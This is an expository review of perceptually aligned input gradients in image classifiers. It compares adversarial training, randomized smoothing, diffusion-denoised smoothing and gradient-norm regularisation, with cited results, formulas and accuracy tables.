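# Perceptual alignment without adversarial training in pretrained and biologically inspired vision models

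## What perceptual alignment means and what adversarial training achieves

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are differentiable, so one can calculate how much a class's score would change if any pixel value changed slightly. These derivatives form the input gradient for that class. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture. For most networks, this picture looks like static. For some, it follows the outlines of the object, and repeatedly changing the original picture in the direction of the gradient for "goldfinch" produces something that looks like a goldfinch. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

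Perceptual alignment became known through networks trained to withstand deliberate tampering with their inputs. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) called it "unique to robust classifiers" in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. Researchers have since reported it in models without such training, including large pretrained models and networks whose first layer imitates the visual cortex. These reports need to be compared with care because the term has several senses, some of the images look as they do partly because of constraints unrelated to the model, and claims of robustness have often turned out to be wrong.

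### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, usually in a way people can't see, so that a model misclassifies it. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a chosen one. The threat model defines the set of changes the attacker may make. Ideally, this set would contain every change that doesn't alter a human observer's judgement of the image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) point out in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that this ideal set can't be defined rigorously. Researchers instead use a ball of radius ε around the image, under one of two measures of distance.

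The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. An attacker limited by it can make small changes across the whole image or larger ones in one place. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 3 spread evenly over them moves each by about two brightness steps, which hardly anyone would notice. A distance of 40 moves each by about 26 steps if spread evenly, and is enough to draw a new object if concentrated on one part of the image.

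Adversarial robustness is a model's accuracy on the worst-case perturbations within a size limit ε, so a robustness figure means little without ε and the norm used to measure it. It usually cannot be measured exactly, because a different attack might succeed where the one tested failed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, takes a small step that increases the loss, moves the image back within the size limit if it has gone outside, and repeats. Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, but not the outcome of random draws at test time.

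A standard model, one trained without a robustness method, has almost no adversarial robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy fell from 76.13% on unaltered test images to 0.13% under an attack with an L2 budget of 3.

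### Adversarial training

The remedy with the best record is to train the network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, and (x, y) is an image and its correct label, drawn from the data distribution D. The perturbation δ comes from S, the set of changes that the threat model allows. The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label, and E is the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most, while in the outer minimum the trainer chooses weights that keep the average loss low even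 under those changes. In practice, one runs a few steps of PGD on each image in a training batch, makes an ordinary weight update on the altered images, and repeats the process on the next batch with the updated network.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues justified trusting PGD empirically. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The quality of the attack matters a good deal. When they trained against a less computationally demanding, single-step attack with larger perturbation limits, the networks overfitted to it and had no resistance to PGD.

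On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their adversarially trained network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. A network of the same type reaches 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. Later variants of the method have improved on these results, but they still trade clean accuracy for robustness. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 0.13% to 35.16% at an L2 budget of 3, while its clean accuracy dropped from 76.13% to 57.90%.

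*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy model of why adversarial training lowers accuracy, which also suggests why it changes the gradients. Suppose the label is +1 or −1. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features are noisy, and each leans towards the label by a tiny amount η. A classifier that averages all the weak features gets more than 99% right. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can reverse the lean of all the weak ones, and the same classifier then gets less than 1% right. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of that size barely affects it. In this setting, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy keeps at most 19% under attack, while one that relies only on the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack. If photographs resemble the toy model, a standard network relies on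 many faint patterns that people do not perceive, and adversarial training pushes it towards the fewer, stronger cues that people do perceive. This last step is an argument by analogy, because the theorem covers only the toy data.

### Gradient masking

PGD needs informative gradients to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking is a defect that makes gradients uninformative to an attacker, so a model seems more robust than it is. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) define it as the gradient at an image being a poor guide to the direction of the closest adversarial examples. These examples still exist, but PGD can miss them because it follows the gradient in the wrong direction.

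In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one in part. They traced the masking to steps with missing or incorrect derivatives, to randomness at test time, and to computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. Attackers can counter each of these, for example by averaging the gradient over many random draws when a defence uses randomness. The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training, and the network from Mądry's group still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

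The same study lists signs that something is probably wrong with a defence: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to the gradients beats one with access, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or a larger perturbation budget, even an unlimited one, does not make attacks more successful. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) provides a counterexample showing that the absence of these signs does not prove a defence is sound.

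A network's robustness has to be tested with attacks, because perceptually aligned gradients do not guarantee it. Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that if following a network's gradient leads to a believable picture of another class, its gradients are unlikely to be useless, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation for its robustness. Other attacks support this for adversarially trained networks, but it does not hold in general. Zhang and colleagues examined a model with strongly aligned gradients and found very little robustness once they attacked it properly.

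### Three phenomena under one name

Researchers have not always meant the same thing by "perceptually aligned gradients". Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) distinguish three phenomena in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*

One sense of perceptual alignment concerns a model's gradient at a single, unaltered image. The gradient shows where the model is sensitive, and when displayed as an image, a robust model's gradient highlights the parts relevant to the class and leaves out distractions such as the background.

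Another concerns following the gradient for many steps. Starting from a photograph or from noise and repeatedly raising the score of a class produces an image that looks like the class. This is a stricter requirement, because the path soon leaves the neighbourhood of any real photograph, and the gradient has to remain meaningful at every point along it.

The remaining phenomenon is the sharper look of noise-averaged gradients. A visualisation method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to a picture many times, computes the input gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. The averaged map is usually cleaner than the raw one. Since the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives,

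$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla_x f(x+\varepsilon)\big],$$

the averaged map is exactly the input gradient of a different classifier, one that averages the network's outputs over noisy copies of its input. A clean SmoothGrad map of a standard network is therefore a fact about that smoothed classifier. The raw gradients of the network itself may be as grainy as ever.

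Perceptually aligned gradients are input gradients that, when followed, change an image in ways people find meaningful for the class. According to Srinivas and colleagues, *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) uses the term for image synthesis, whereas Ganz and colleagues use it for gradients that highlight relevant features. Yet Ganz and colleagues test for the property by synthesis, changing images a long way towards a target class and inspecting the results. Synthesis is also the better basis for comparing models, since a gradient map can trace an object's edges without containing anything specific to the class.

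### The findings of 2019

The baseline comes from three papers on adversarially trained networks, all by one MIT group and available by mid-2019.

Tsipras and colleagues compared the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with its classes merged into a few broad groups. They only scaled and clipped the gradients before displaying them. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks showed edges and other features of the object. They then ran PGD with a much larger budget than they had used in training. For the reduced ImageNet, they trained with an L2 budget of 1 and generated the images with a budget of 40. Attacking the adversarially trained networks produced images that people could mistake for another class, and blending the original and final images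 gave a smooth transition between the two classes. The same procedure on a standard network produced what Kaur and colleagues call a "grainy-looking version of the original image".

Santurkar and colleagues used this to generate images. For each class they fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to its training pictures, drew a blurry seed from it, and ran 60 PGD steps to raise the class score within an L2 distance of 40, without a regulariser. The ImageNet results scored 259.0 on the Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently and variedly, against 233.1 for BigGAN, then the leading image generator. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better. The group reasonably suggested that the Inception Score was high because the generated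 images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too, and the score relies on another classifier. The high score is therefore weak evidence of realism. The seeds also carry a class's typical colours and layout, which makes the optimisation easier, though the experiments that start from photographs of other classes lack this advantage.

Turning zebras into horses did not work as expected with an L∞-robust classifier trained to tell the two apart, apparently because it had come to associate "horse" with blue sky. The gradient reflects whatever features the classifier uses, and these may include the background even when the classifier is robust.

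Engstrom and colleagues studied the activations of the layer just before the output, which they call the representation R(x). They took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂ and searched for a change δ to the source that minimises the distance ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂. With a standard network, the resulting image matches the target's representation but still looks like the source. With an adversarially trained network, the image comes to resemble the target, even when the search starts from pure noise and even for classes absent from the training data. They also ran the search with limits on the size of δ. A small change was enough to approach the target's representation in the standard network, but the adversarially trained network required a limit much larger than the budget used in training. The resemblance it produces is therefore not merely a by-product of insensitivity to changes within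 that budget.

All three papers rely on images that the researchers and their readers judged by eye, and Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments on gradients exploratory. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), claims that robust vision models align with human perception rested mostly on visualisations. Judging by eye is probably good enough to tell a recognisable animal from static. It is much less adequate for ranking two models that both produce something half-recognisable.

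### How researchers test for alignment

The most common test is the large-epsilon targeted attack, in which one picks a target class and a large perturbation budget, follows the gradient, and inspects the resulting image. Kaur and colleagues define the problem as finding the image within L2 distance ε of the starting image that gives the target class the highest score, with ε = 40 for ImageNet images. The test is direct and takes little compute, but the outcome depends on the budget, the number of steps and the quantity maximised, so these must be the same for a fair comparison between models.

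Model inversion optimises an image until its representation in a model matches a chosen class, text or image. When the target is an image, researchers can compare the result with it directly, whereas a class name has no single correct image to compare against.

A model metamer is an image generated from noise to produce the same activations in a model layer as a given natural image. If people cannot tell what the metamer shows, the layer's activations do not capture differences that matter to human vision. A later study tested this by asking people what metamers showed and counting correct answers.

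A more recent test uses diffusion models instead of observers. These image generators turn noise into pictures by removing it gradually. To do this, they estimate the score, which is the direction in which an image would become more probable as a natural image. Srinivas and colleagues measure the perceptual similarity between the score and a classifier's input gradient. The resulting number measures agreement with only one reference. Ganz and colleagues observe that there are countless meaningful directions in which to change a picture to look more like a given class, so a gradient could be meaningful and still differ from the score.

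### What an image prior adds

Long before 2019, people made attractive pictures from standard networks by using an image prior, which is any constraint added to the optimisation that favours natural-looking images. One such prior is a penalty P(x) that grows with the jaggedness of the image. The optimisation then maximises the class score minus λP(x), where λ sets the penalty's weight. Each step follows the model's gradient minus λ times the gradient of P, and the gradient of P is the same function of the image for every network. Other priors work by averaging. If the image is randomly shifted or rotated between steps, the parts of the gradient that depend on exact pixel positions tend to cancel, while the parts that persist across these changes add up. Building the image from coarse components as well as fine ones has a related effect.

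A raw gradient can be mostly noise and still contain a faint component related to the class. A prior suppresses the noise at every step, so the faint component accumulates over hundreds of steps. The resulting image proves that the network has some visual information about the class, since the prior alone could not distinguish one class from another. The network's gradients may still not be aligned, because following them without the prior would have produced noise.

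Engstrom and colleagues argue that using a prior in the optimisation makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the prior's, and that the resulting inversions are not fully faithful to the model. They also found that adding random jitter and rotation improved pictures from VGG16, a standard network known for good visualisations, but these pictures remained far less recognisable than those from the adversarially trained network without any prior. That result covers particular networks and priors of the time, and stronger priors could narrow the gap. Identifying what a model contributes requires either its pictures without the prior or pictures from other models under the same prior for comparison.

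This matters particularly for CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained both on 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training computes the similarity between every image and every text, then adjusts the weights so that each image lies closer to its own text than to the other N − 1, and each text closer to its own image. This contrastive training does not search for worst-case perturbations. The trained model classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Its input gradient is the derivative of the image-text similarity with respect to the pixels, so one can use it to change an image toward any text description.

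### Three separate questions about necessity

Whether alignment "needs robustness" is really three questions, and the evidence for each looks different.

A model that has perceptually aligned gradients without adversarial training would show that such training is not necessary for alignment, however robust the model is.

A counterexample to the claim that perceptual alignment requires adversarial robustness would be a model whose raw gradients show recognisable class features without an image prior, and whose accuracy collapses under a competent attack at small perturbation budgets. The budgets must be small because robustness comes in degrees. Ganz and colleagues cite 2020 work by Aggarwal and others that found aligned gradients in networks adversarially trained with only small budgets, so a model may look fragile at the customary ε and still have the modest robustness that alignment requires.

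Srinivas and colleagues propose a weaker condition that might be enough for perceptual alignment. They call it off-manifold robustness, and a model has it when it is less sensitive to changes that lead away from natural images than to changes that stay among them. It is a ratio between these two sensitivities, averaged over random noise, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the absolute effect of the single worst change. In principle, a model could therefore have off-manifold robustness but hardly any adversarial robustness.

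Ganz and colleagues tested the converse, whether alignment brings robustness. They trained classifiers only on clean images and added a penalty whenever the input gradient for a class pointed away from a reference direction, such as the direction from the current image towards an example of that class. They report that the resulting models were substantially more robust than standard ones. If that holds generally, models with aligned gradients but no robustness should be rare, at least among those that acquire the alignment in training.

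The possible outcomes for any one model fit in a small table.

| | Gradients perceptually aligned | Gradients not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially robust | Consistent with the 2019 claim; if the robustness came from another method, adversarial training is not necessary for alignment | Robustness does not guarantee alignment |
| Not adversarially robust | Robustness is not necessary for alignment | Consistent with the 2019 claim |

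The adversarially trained networks of 2019 are in the top-left cell, and the standard networks are in the bottom-right. The bottom-left cell determines whether robustness is necessary for perceptual alignment, and a model belongs there only if its pictures remain perceptually aligned without any image prior. One successful attack places a model in the lower row, but placing it in the upper row requires more evidence, because strong attacks fitted to that model must have failed.

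## Randomized smoothing: averaging a classifier over noise

The 2019 experiments did not settle whether perceptual alignment came from adversarial training in particular or from robustness in general. To find out, Kaur and colleagues made a network robust by another method, randomized smoothing, and looked at its gradients. Randomized smoothing classifies an image by averaging a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image. In its basic form, the method does not search for adversarial examples, and unlike adversarial training, it provides a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

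### From a noisy network to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from a base network f, which they trained in the ordinary way but on images with Gaussian noise, an independent random number with standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. Because the noise is random, training doesn't require a search for the changes that hurt the network most. A network trained only on clean photographs would classify noisy images badly, because at moderately large σ they look like nothing in its training data.

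The smoothed classifier gives each class the average score that the base network assigns to it over noisy copies of the image x:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

It then picks the class with the highest average. In the version that Cohen and colleagues analysed, the base network casts a single vote for each noisy copy, so a class's average is the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to it. Let p_A be this probability for the top class and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image with an L2 norm below

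$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The theorem assumes nothing about the base network's architecture or training. It is also tight: given only these two probabilities, one cannot guarantee a larger radius.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the top class has probability 0.99 and the runner-up has 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise has a norm of about 0.5 × √150,528, or 194, which is 167 times R.

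The two numbers differ so much because the noise spreads over 150,528 directions, whereas an attacker puts the whole change into one. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5 along any one direction. The least robust base network consistent with p_A = 0.99 has a flat boundary between the two classes, perpendicular to the attacker's change. This boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the image for 99% of the noisy copies to fall on the correct side. Moving the image more than 1.16 toward the boundary puts more than half of the copies on the wrong side.

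Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them by Monte Carlo sampling. To certify an image, they ran 100 noisy copies through the network to guess the top class, then another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. They used one minus this bound as the upper bound on p_B. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. The sample size limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Prediction alone takes much less computation, since 100 copies are usually enough, and the procedure abstains when the vote is too close.

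Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. Apart from a small sampling error, it can't overestimate robustness, as accuracy under attack can. Gradient masking can't inflate it because the proof doesn't use gradients. For a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues report 57% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 37% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.

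### The pictures from a smoothed network

Kaur and colleagues took this ResNet-50 and repeated the experiments that Santurkar and colleagues had run on adversarially trained networks. They started from a randomly chosen photograph x₀, picked a random target class t, and solved

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x-x_0\|_2\le 40}\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\mathrm{logits}(x+\varepsilon)_t\big].$$

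The logits are the class scores just before the network converts them into probabilities. At each of 300 PGD steps, Kaur and colleagues drew 20 noise samples, computed the gradient of the target logit at each noisy copy of the image, and moved the original in the direction of the average gradient. They added no regulariser or other image prior.

The smoothed network's pictures took on recognisable features of the target class, as did those of an adversarially trained network. A standard ResNet-50 only added something like noise to the original photograph. The comparison was not perfectly matched, because the standard network used a step size of 2.8 instead of 0.7, but that difference seems unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

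They also generated images from blurry class-specific seeds. The results resembled the classes but often did not form coherent scenes. A picture of a solar dish, for instance, contained several overlapping dishes.

Kaur and colleagues compared noise levels (σ) of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. At the largest, the attack tended to produce a single coherent object of the target class, while at the smallest it scattered features of the class across the image. A likely reason, which the experiment does not test, is that heavy noise hides fine detail, so a network can recognise a class only by its larger structures, and changes that follow its gradient have to form those structures. Cohen and colleagues had trained each base network at its own σ, so the training noise and the test-time noise changed together.

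All of this evidence is visual. Kaur and colleagues ran no study with human participants to measure how often people could recognise the pictures or name the target class. They chose the photographs and targets at random, which makes it less likely that the published examples are unusually good. The difference from the standard network is clear enough to accept from the pictures alone, but a claim that smoothing aligns gradients as well as adversarial training does would need measurements.

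If one accepts the pictures as evidence of perceptual alignment, then alignment does not require adversarial training. It may still require robustness, because the smoothed network has a robustness certificate. Kaur and colleagues took the result as support for the idea that alignment may be a general property of robust classifiers. The smoothed network belongs in the top-left cell of the table of possible outcomes, with the adversarially trained networks.

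But the certificate alone does not explain the pictures. It covers changes of up to about 1.9, whereas the attack moves the image by up to 40, or 80 standard deviations of the noise along the direction of the move. Noisy copies of the starting and final images therefore come from regions that hardly overlap. Something about the network's gradients must stay meaningful far outside the range the certificate covers.

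### Noise in training or averaging at test time

A smoothed network differs from a standard one because its base network was trained with noise and its gradient is averaged over noisy copies of the input. Either difference could be responsible for the alignment. Kaur and colleagues did not separate the two, but their paper's appendix on image generation contains some evidence.

They first varied the number of noise samples per step from 1 to 75. Using more than 20 made little difference. With a single sample, the pictures looked slightly less developed, and a terrier, for example, had fewer ears. If each step uses fresh noise, as is usual in this kind of optimisation, 300 steps with one sample each still combine 300 noisy gradients. The small difference would then not show that averaging hardly matters or that noise training explains the results. The experiment also never uses the base network's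 gradient at the clean image, because every gradient comes from a noisy copy.

They also varied what the attack optimises. Maximising the average logit gave more convincing pictures than minimising the smoothed classifier's cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of its average probability for the target class. The certificate applies to the average probability or the vote, not to the average logit, so the best pictures come from a classifier closely related to the certified one. Part of the difference in picture quality may come from gradient estimation, because averaging sampled gradients gives an unbiased estimate for the logit, while the estimate they used for the cross-entropy loss is biased.

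The appendix's comparison of training methods is its most useful evidence on whether perceptual alignment requires adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues replaced the base network with one from SmoothAdv, a method that adversarially trains the smoothed classifier and gives it a much higher certified accuracy. The images looked about as good as before, so neither the adversarial training nor the extra robustness brought a perceptual gain that was obvious by eye.

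SmoothGrad, the visualisation method that averages input gradients over noisy copies, comes closer to separating the two factors. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *SmoothGrad* with the formula

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x S_c(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where S_c is the network's score for class c. If this score is the logit, the formula is the same as the gradient estimate that Kaur and colleagues used. Their attack follows the SmoothGrad map of a noise-trained network for 300 steps.

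Smilkov and colleagues suspected that raw gradient maps look noisy because the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. To illustrate this, they varied an image along a short line in input space. The first and last versions looked identical to people, and the network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel still changed considerably. Averaging the gradient over nearby images would remove such fluctuations and leave the part that is stable across the neighbourhood.

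They then tested noise in training and noise at evaluation, separately and together, on a small network for handwritten digits and on Inception, a large convolutional network for photographs. Each made the maps cleaner on its own, and the two together gave the most coherent maps, so the effects seem to add up. This evidence is also visual, and it concerns maps at unaltered images, which are a weaker test than synthesis. Smilkov and colleagues found that a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, while Kaur and colleagues used 25–100%. At the higher levels used by Kaur and colleagues, an ordinary network often fails to recognise the noisy copies, so averaging its gradients might not help. Training noise may also need to be large, since in a later experiment small random perturbations during training did not make model metamers more recognisable.

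Averaging is part of a smoothed classifier, because its predictions use the same average. An analyst who applies SmoothGrad to a standard network adds the averaging from outside the model, and it works much like the random shifts and rotations used as image priors.

Running Kaur and colleagues' attack with the raw gradients of the noise-trained base network, and again with averaged gradients from a standard network, would settle most of this. The run with raw gradients would be especially informative because the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. If the base network's raw gradients produced recognisable objects, researchers could attack that network directly to see how robust it is.

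### A theorem about training with noise

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) offer a mathematical account of the noise-training half in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. They consider the ordinary cross-entropy loss, averaged over training images with added Gaussian noise of variance v = σ². Write R(v) for this loss, p_θ(y|x) for the probability that the network assigns to label y, and p(x|y) for the distribution of real images with that label. For small v,

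$$R(v) \approx R(0) + \frac{v}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y|x)^{\top}\,\nabla_x \log p(x|y)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss on clean images. The second compares, at each training image, the direction that raises the network's confidence in the correct label fastest with the direction that makes the image a more probable member of its class. Training with noise thus ties the input gradient to the distribution of images, although the network isn't trained to generate images. Pang and colleagues present this as further evidence that robust learning has generative properties, and they cite the pictures from smoothed networks as consistent with it.

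The sign of the second term makes the connection less direct than it sounds. Training minimises the loss, so it pushes the product of the two directions down. As Pang and colleagues note, this encourages the input gradient to match the negative of the direction towards more probable images of the class. If this were the only effect, following the gradient would lead away from typical members of the class, but the pictures show the opposite.

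A short calculation resolves part of the puzzle. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(x|y) is the sum of the gradients of log p(y|x) and log p(x). For a classifier whose probabilities are exactly right, the contribution from log p(x) averages to zero over the labels, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big\|\nabla_x \log p(y|x)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

For such a classifier, the added term is half the noise variance times the average squared length of the input gradient. This is never negative, so training with noise favours shorter gradients. That doesn't imply that the remaining gradients are the perceptually meaningful ones. Srinivas and colleagues address that with their off-manifold account, which they also tested on smoothed networks. Pang and colleagues' approximation holds only for small noise, whereas the σ of 0.5 in the main experiments is large. The approximation also doesn't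 cover averaging at test time.

### Smoothing with pretrained parts

Training a base network on noisy images lowers its accuracy and rules out using a large existing classifier as is. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an unchanged pretrained classifier, so that the classifier receives a cleaned-up image. The certificate still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base network in the theorem.

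That method required training new denoisers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a pretrained diffusion model instead. The system adds Gaussian noise to the image and finds the stage of the diffusion process with the same noise level. It then runs the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image and passes the estimate to the classifier. For ImageNet, the paper combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a pretrained 305-million-parameter classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images, without retraining either.

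| ImageNet system | Certified at L2 0.5 | Certified at L2 1.0 | Certified at L2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues: network trained on noise | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| *Denoised Smoothing*: custom denoiser, pretrained classifier | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | – |
| Carlini and colleagues: both parts pretrained | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The figures in brackets are the same systems' accuracies on unattacked images. At a radius of 0.5, the best earlier method had reached 57%. The advantage disappears at large radii, where some specially trained networks do better. One certifies 23.4% at a radius of 3. Carlini and colleagues suspect that a diffusion model given a very noisy image invents content, sometimes from the wrong class. In their tests, running the full step-by-step diffusion process made this worse, producing sharper pictures with details absent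 from the original. A single pass gave blurry but mostly faithful pictures.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) examined the denoiser's errors. If ε is the true noise, scaled to unit variance, and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, the classifier receives x + σ(ε − ε̂) instead of x. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew with σ. To make the classifier robust to these errors, they search for the noise that causes the most damaging error after denoising and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report the best certified accuracy so far on three standard datasets, including ImageNet. However, this is adversarial training applied to the noise, so their classifier cannot serve as evidence about models trained without adversarial training.

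*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also uses a pretrained diffusion model and BEiT. It tests them on 250 ImageNet images with heavier noise (σ from 1.0 to 2.0). Voting over five denoised versions instead of using one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images.

Nobody appears to have measured the perceptual alignment of any of these systems. Carlini and colleagues report accuracies, certificates and examples of denoised images, but no input gradients. The test would be to run the large-epsilon targeted attack on the whole system and look at the resulting images.

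The result would be harder to interpret than for a smoothed ResNet-50, because the gradient passes back through the diffusion model before it reaches the pixels. A good denoiser removes whatever does not belong in a natural image, so unnatural changes to the input have little effect on the output and contribute little to the gradient. The diffusion model would in effect act as an image prior, and the pictures might look natural because of it rather than the classifier. Swapping the classifier while keeping the denoiser fixed would help separate their effects. The diffusion model in the ImageNet system learned without class labels, so features specific to the target class would have to come from the classifier. Even a clear success would not show alignment without robustness, because each of these systems has a robustness certificate.

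## Gradient penalties and the theory of why robust gradients look meaningful

For a classifier with accurate probabilities, training on slightly noisy images amounts to a penalty on the length of the input gradient. One can also impose that penalty directly, without the noise. Networks trained this way are important evidence about perceptual alignment because they are robust, their training includes no altered images, and the penalty is simple enough to analyse.

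### Penalising the gradient

Gradient-norm regularisation adds the squared length of the input gradient to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's output, ℓ is the classification loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Minimising the second term involves differentiating the gradient with respect to the network's weights, which requires extra passes through the network but no search for adversarial examples.

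With a single output and a squared-error loss, small noise of variance σ² in the input images adds σ²‖∇f‖² to the loss, plus a term that averages to zero if the network's errors do. Training with noise then matches a gradient penalty with λ = σ², although Srinivas and colleagues note that the equivalence requires infinitely many noisy copies of each image.

The penalty is also a crude form of adversarial training. If the loss were linear around each image, a perturbation of L2 size ε could raise it by at most ε times the L2 norm of the loss gradient. For a perturbation of L∞ size ε, the limit is ε times the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values. A gradient penalty therefore replaces the search for the worst perturbation with a one-step estimate, which fails if the loss curves sharply within the allowed range of perturbations.

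For years this estimate seemed too crude for large datasets. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) made it work on ImageNet. They started from a standard pretrained Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, and trained it with a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients.

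| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ 1/255 | L∞ 2/255 | L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the penalty took about 63% as much computing time per batch as adversarial training. How well it worked depended on the network's activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The common ReLU function has a kink at zero, so a ReLU network's gradient jumps as the input changes, and minimising a penalty on that gradient works badly. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 reached 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack using ReLU and 30.00% using GeLU, a smooth alternative. With adversarial training, the same two networks differed by about one percentage point.

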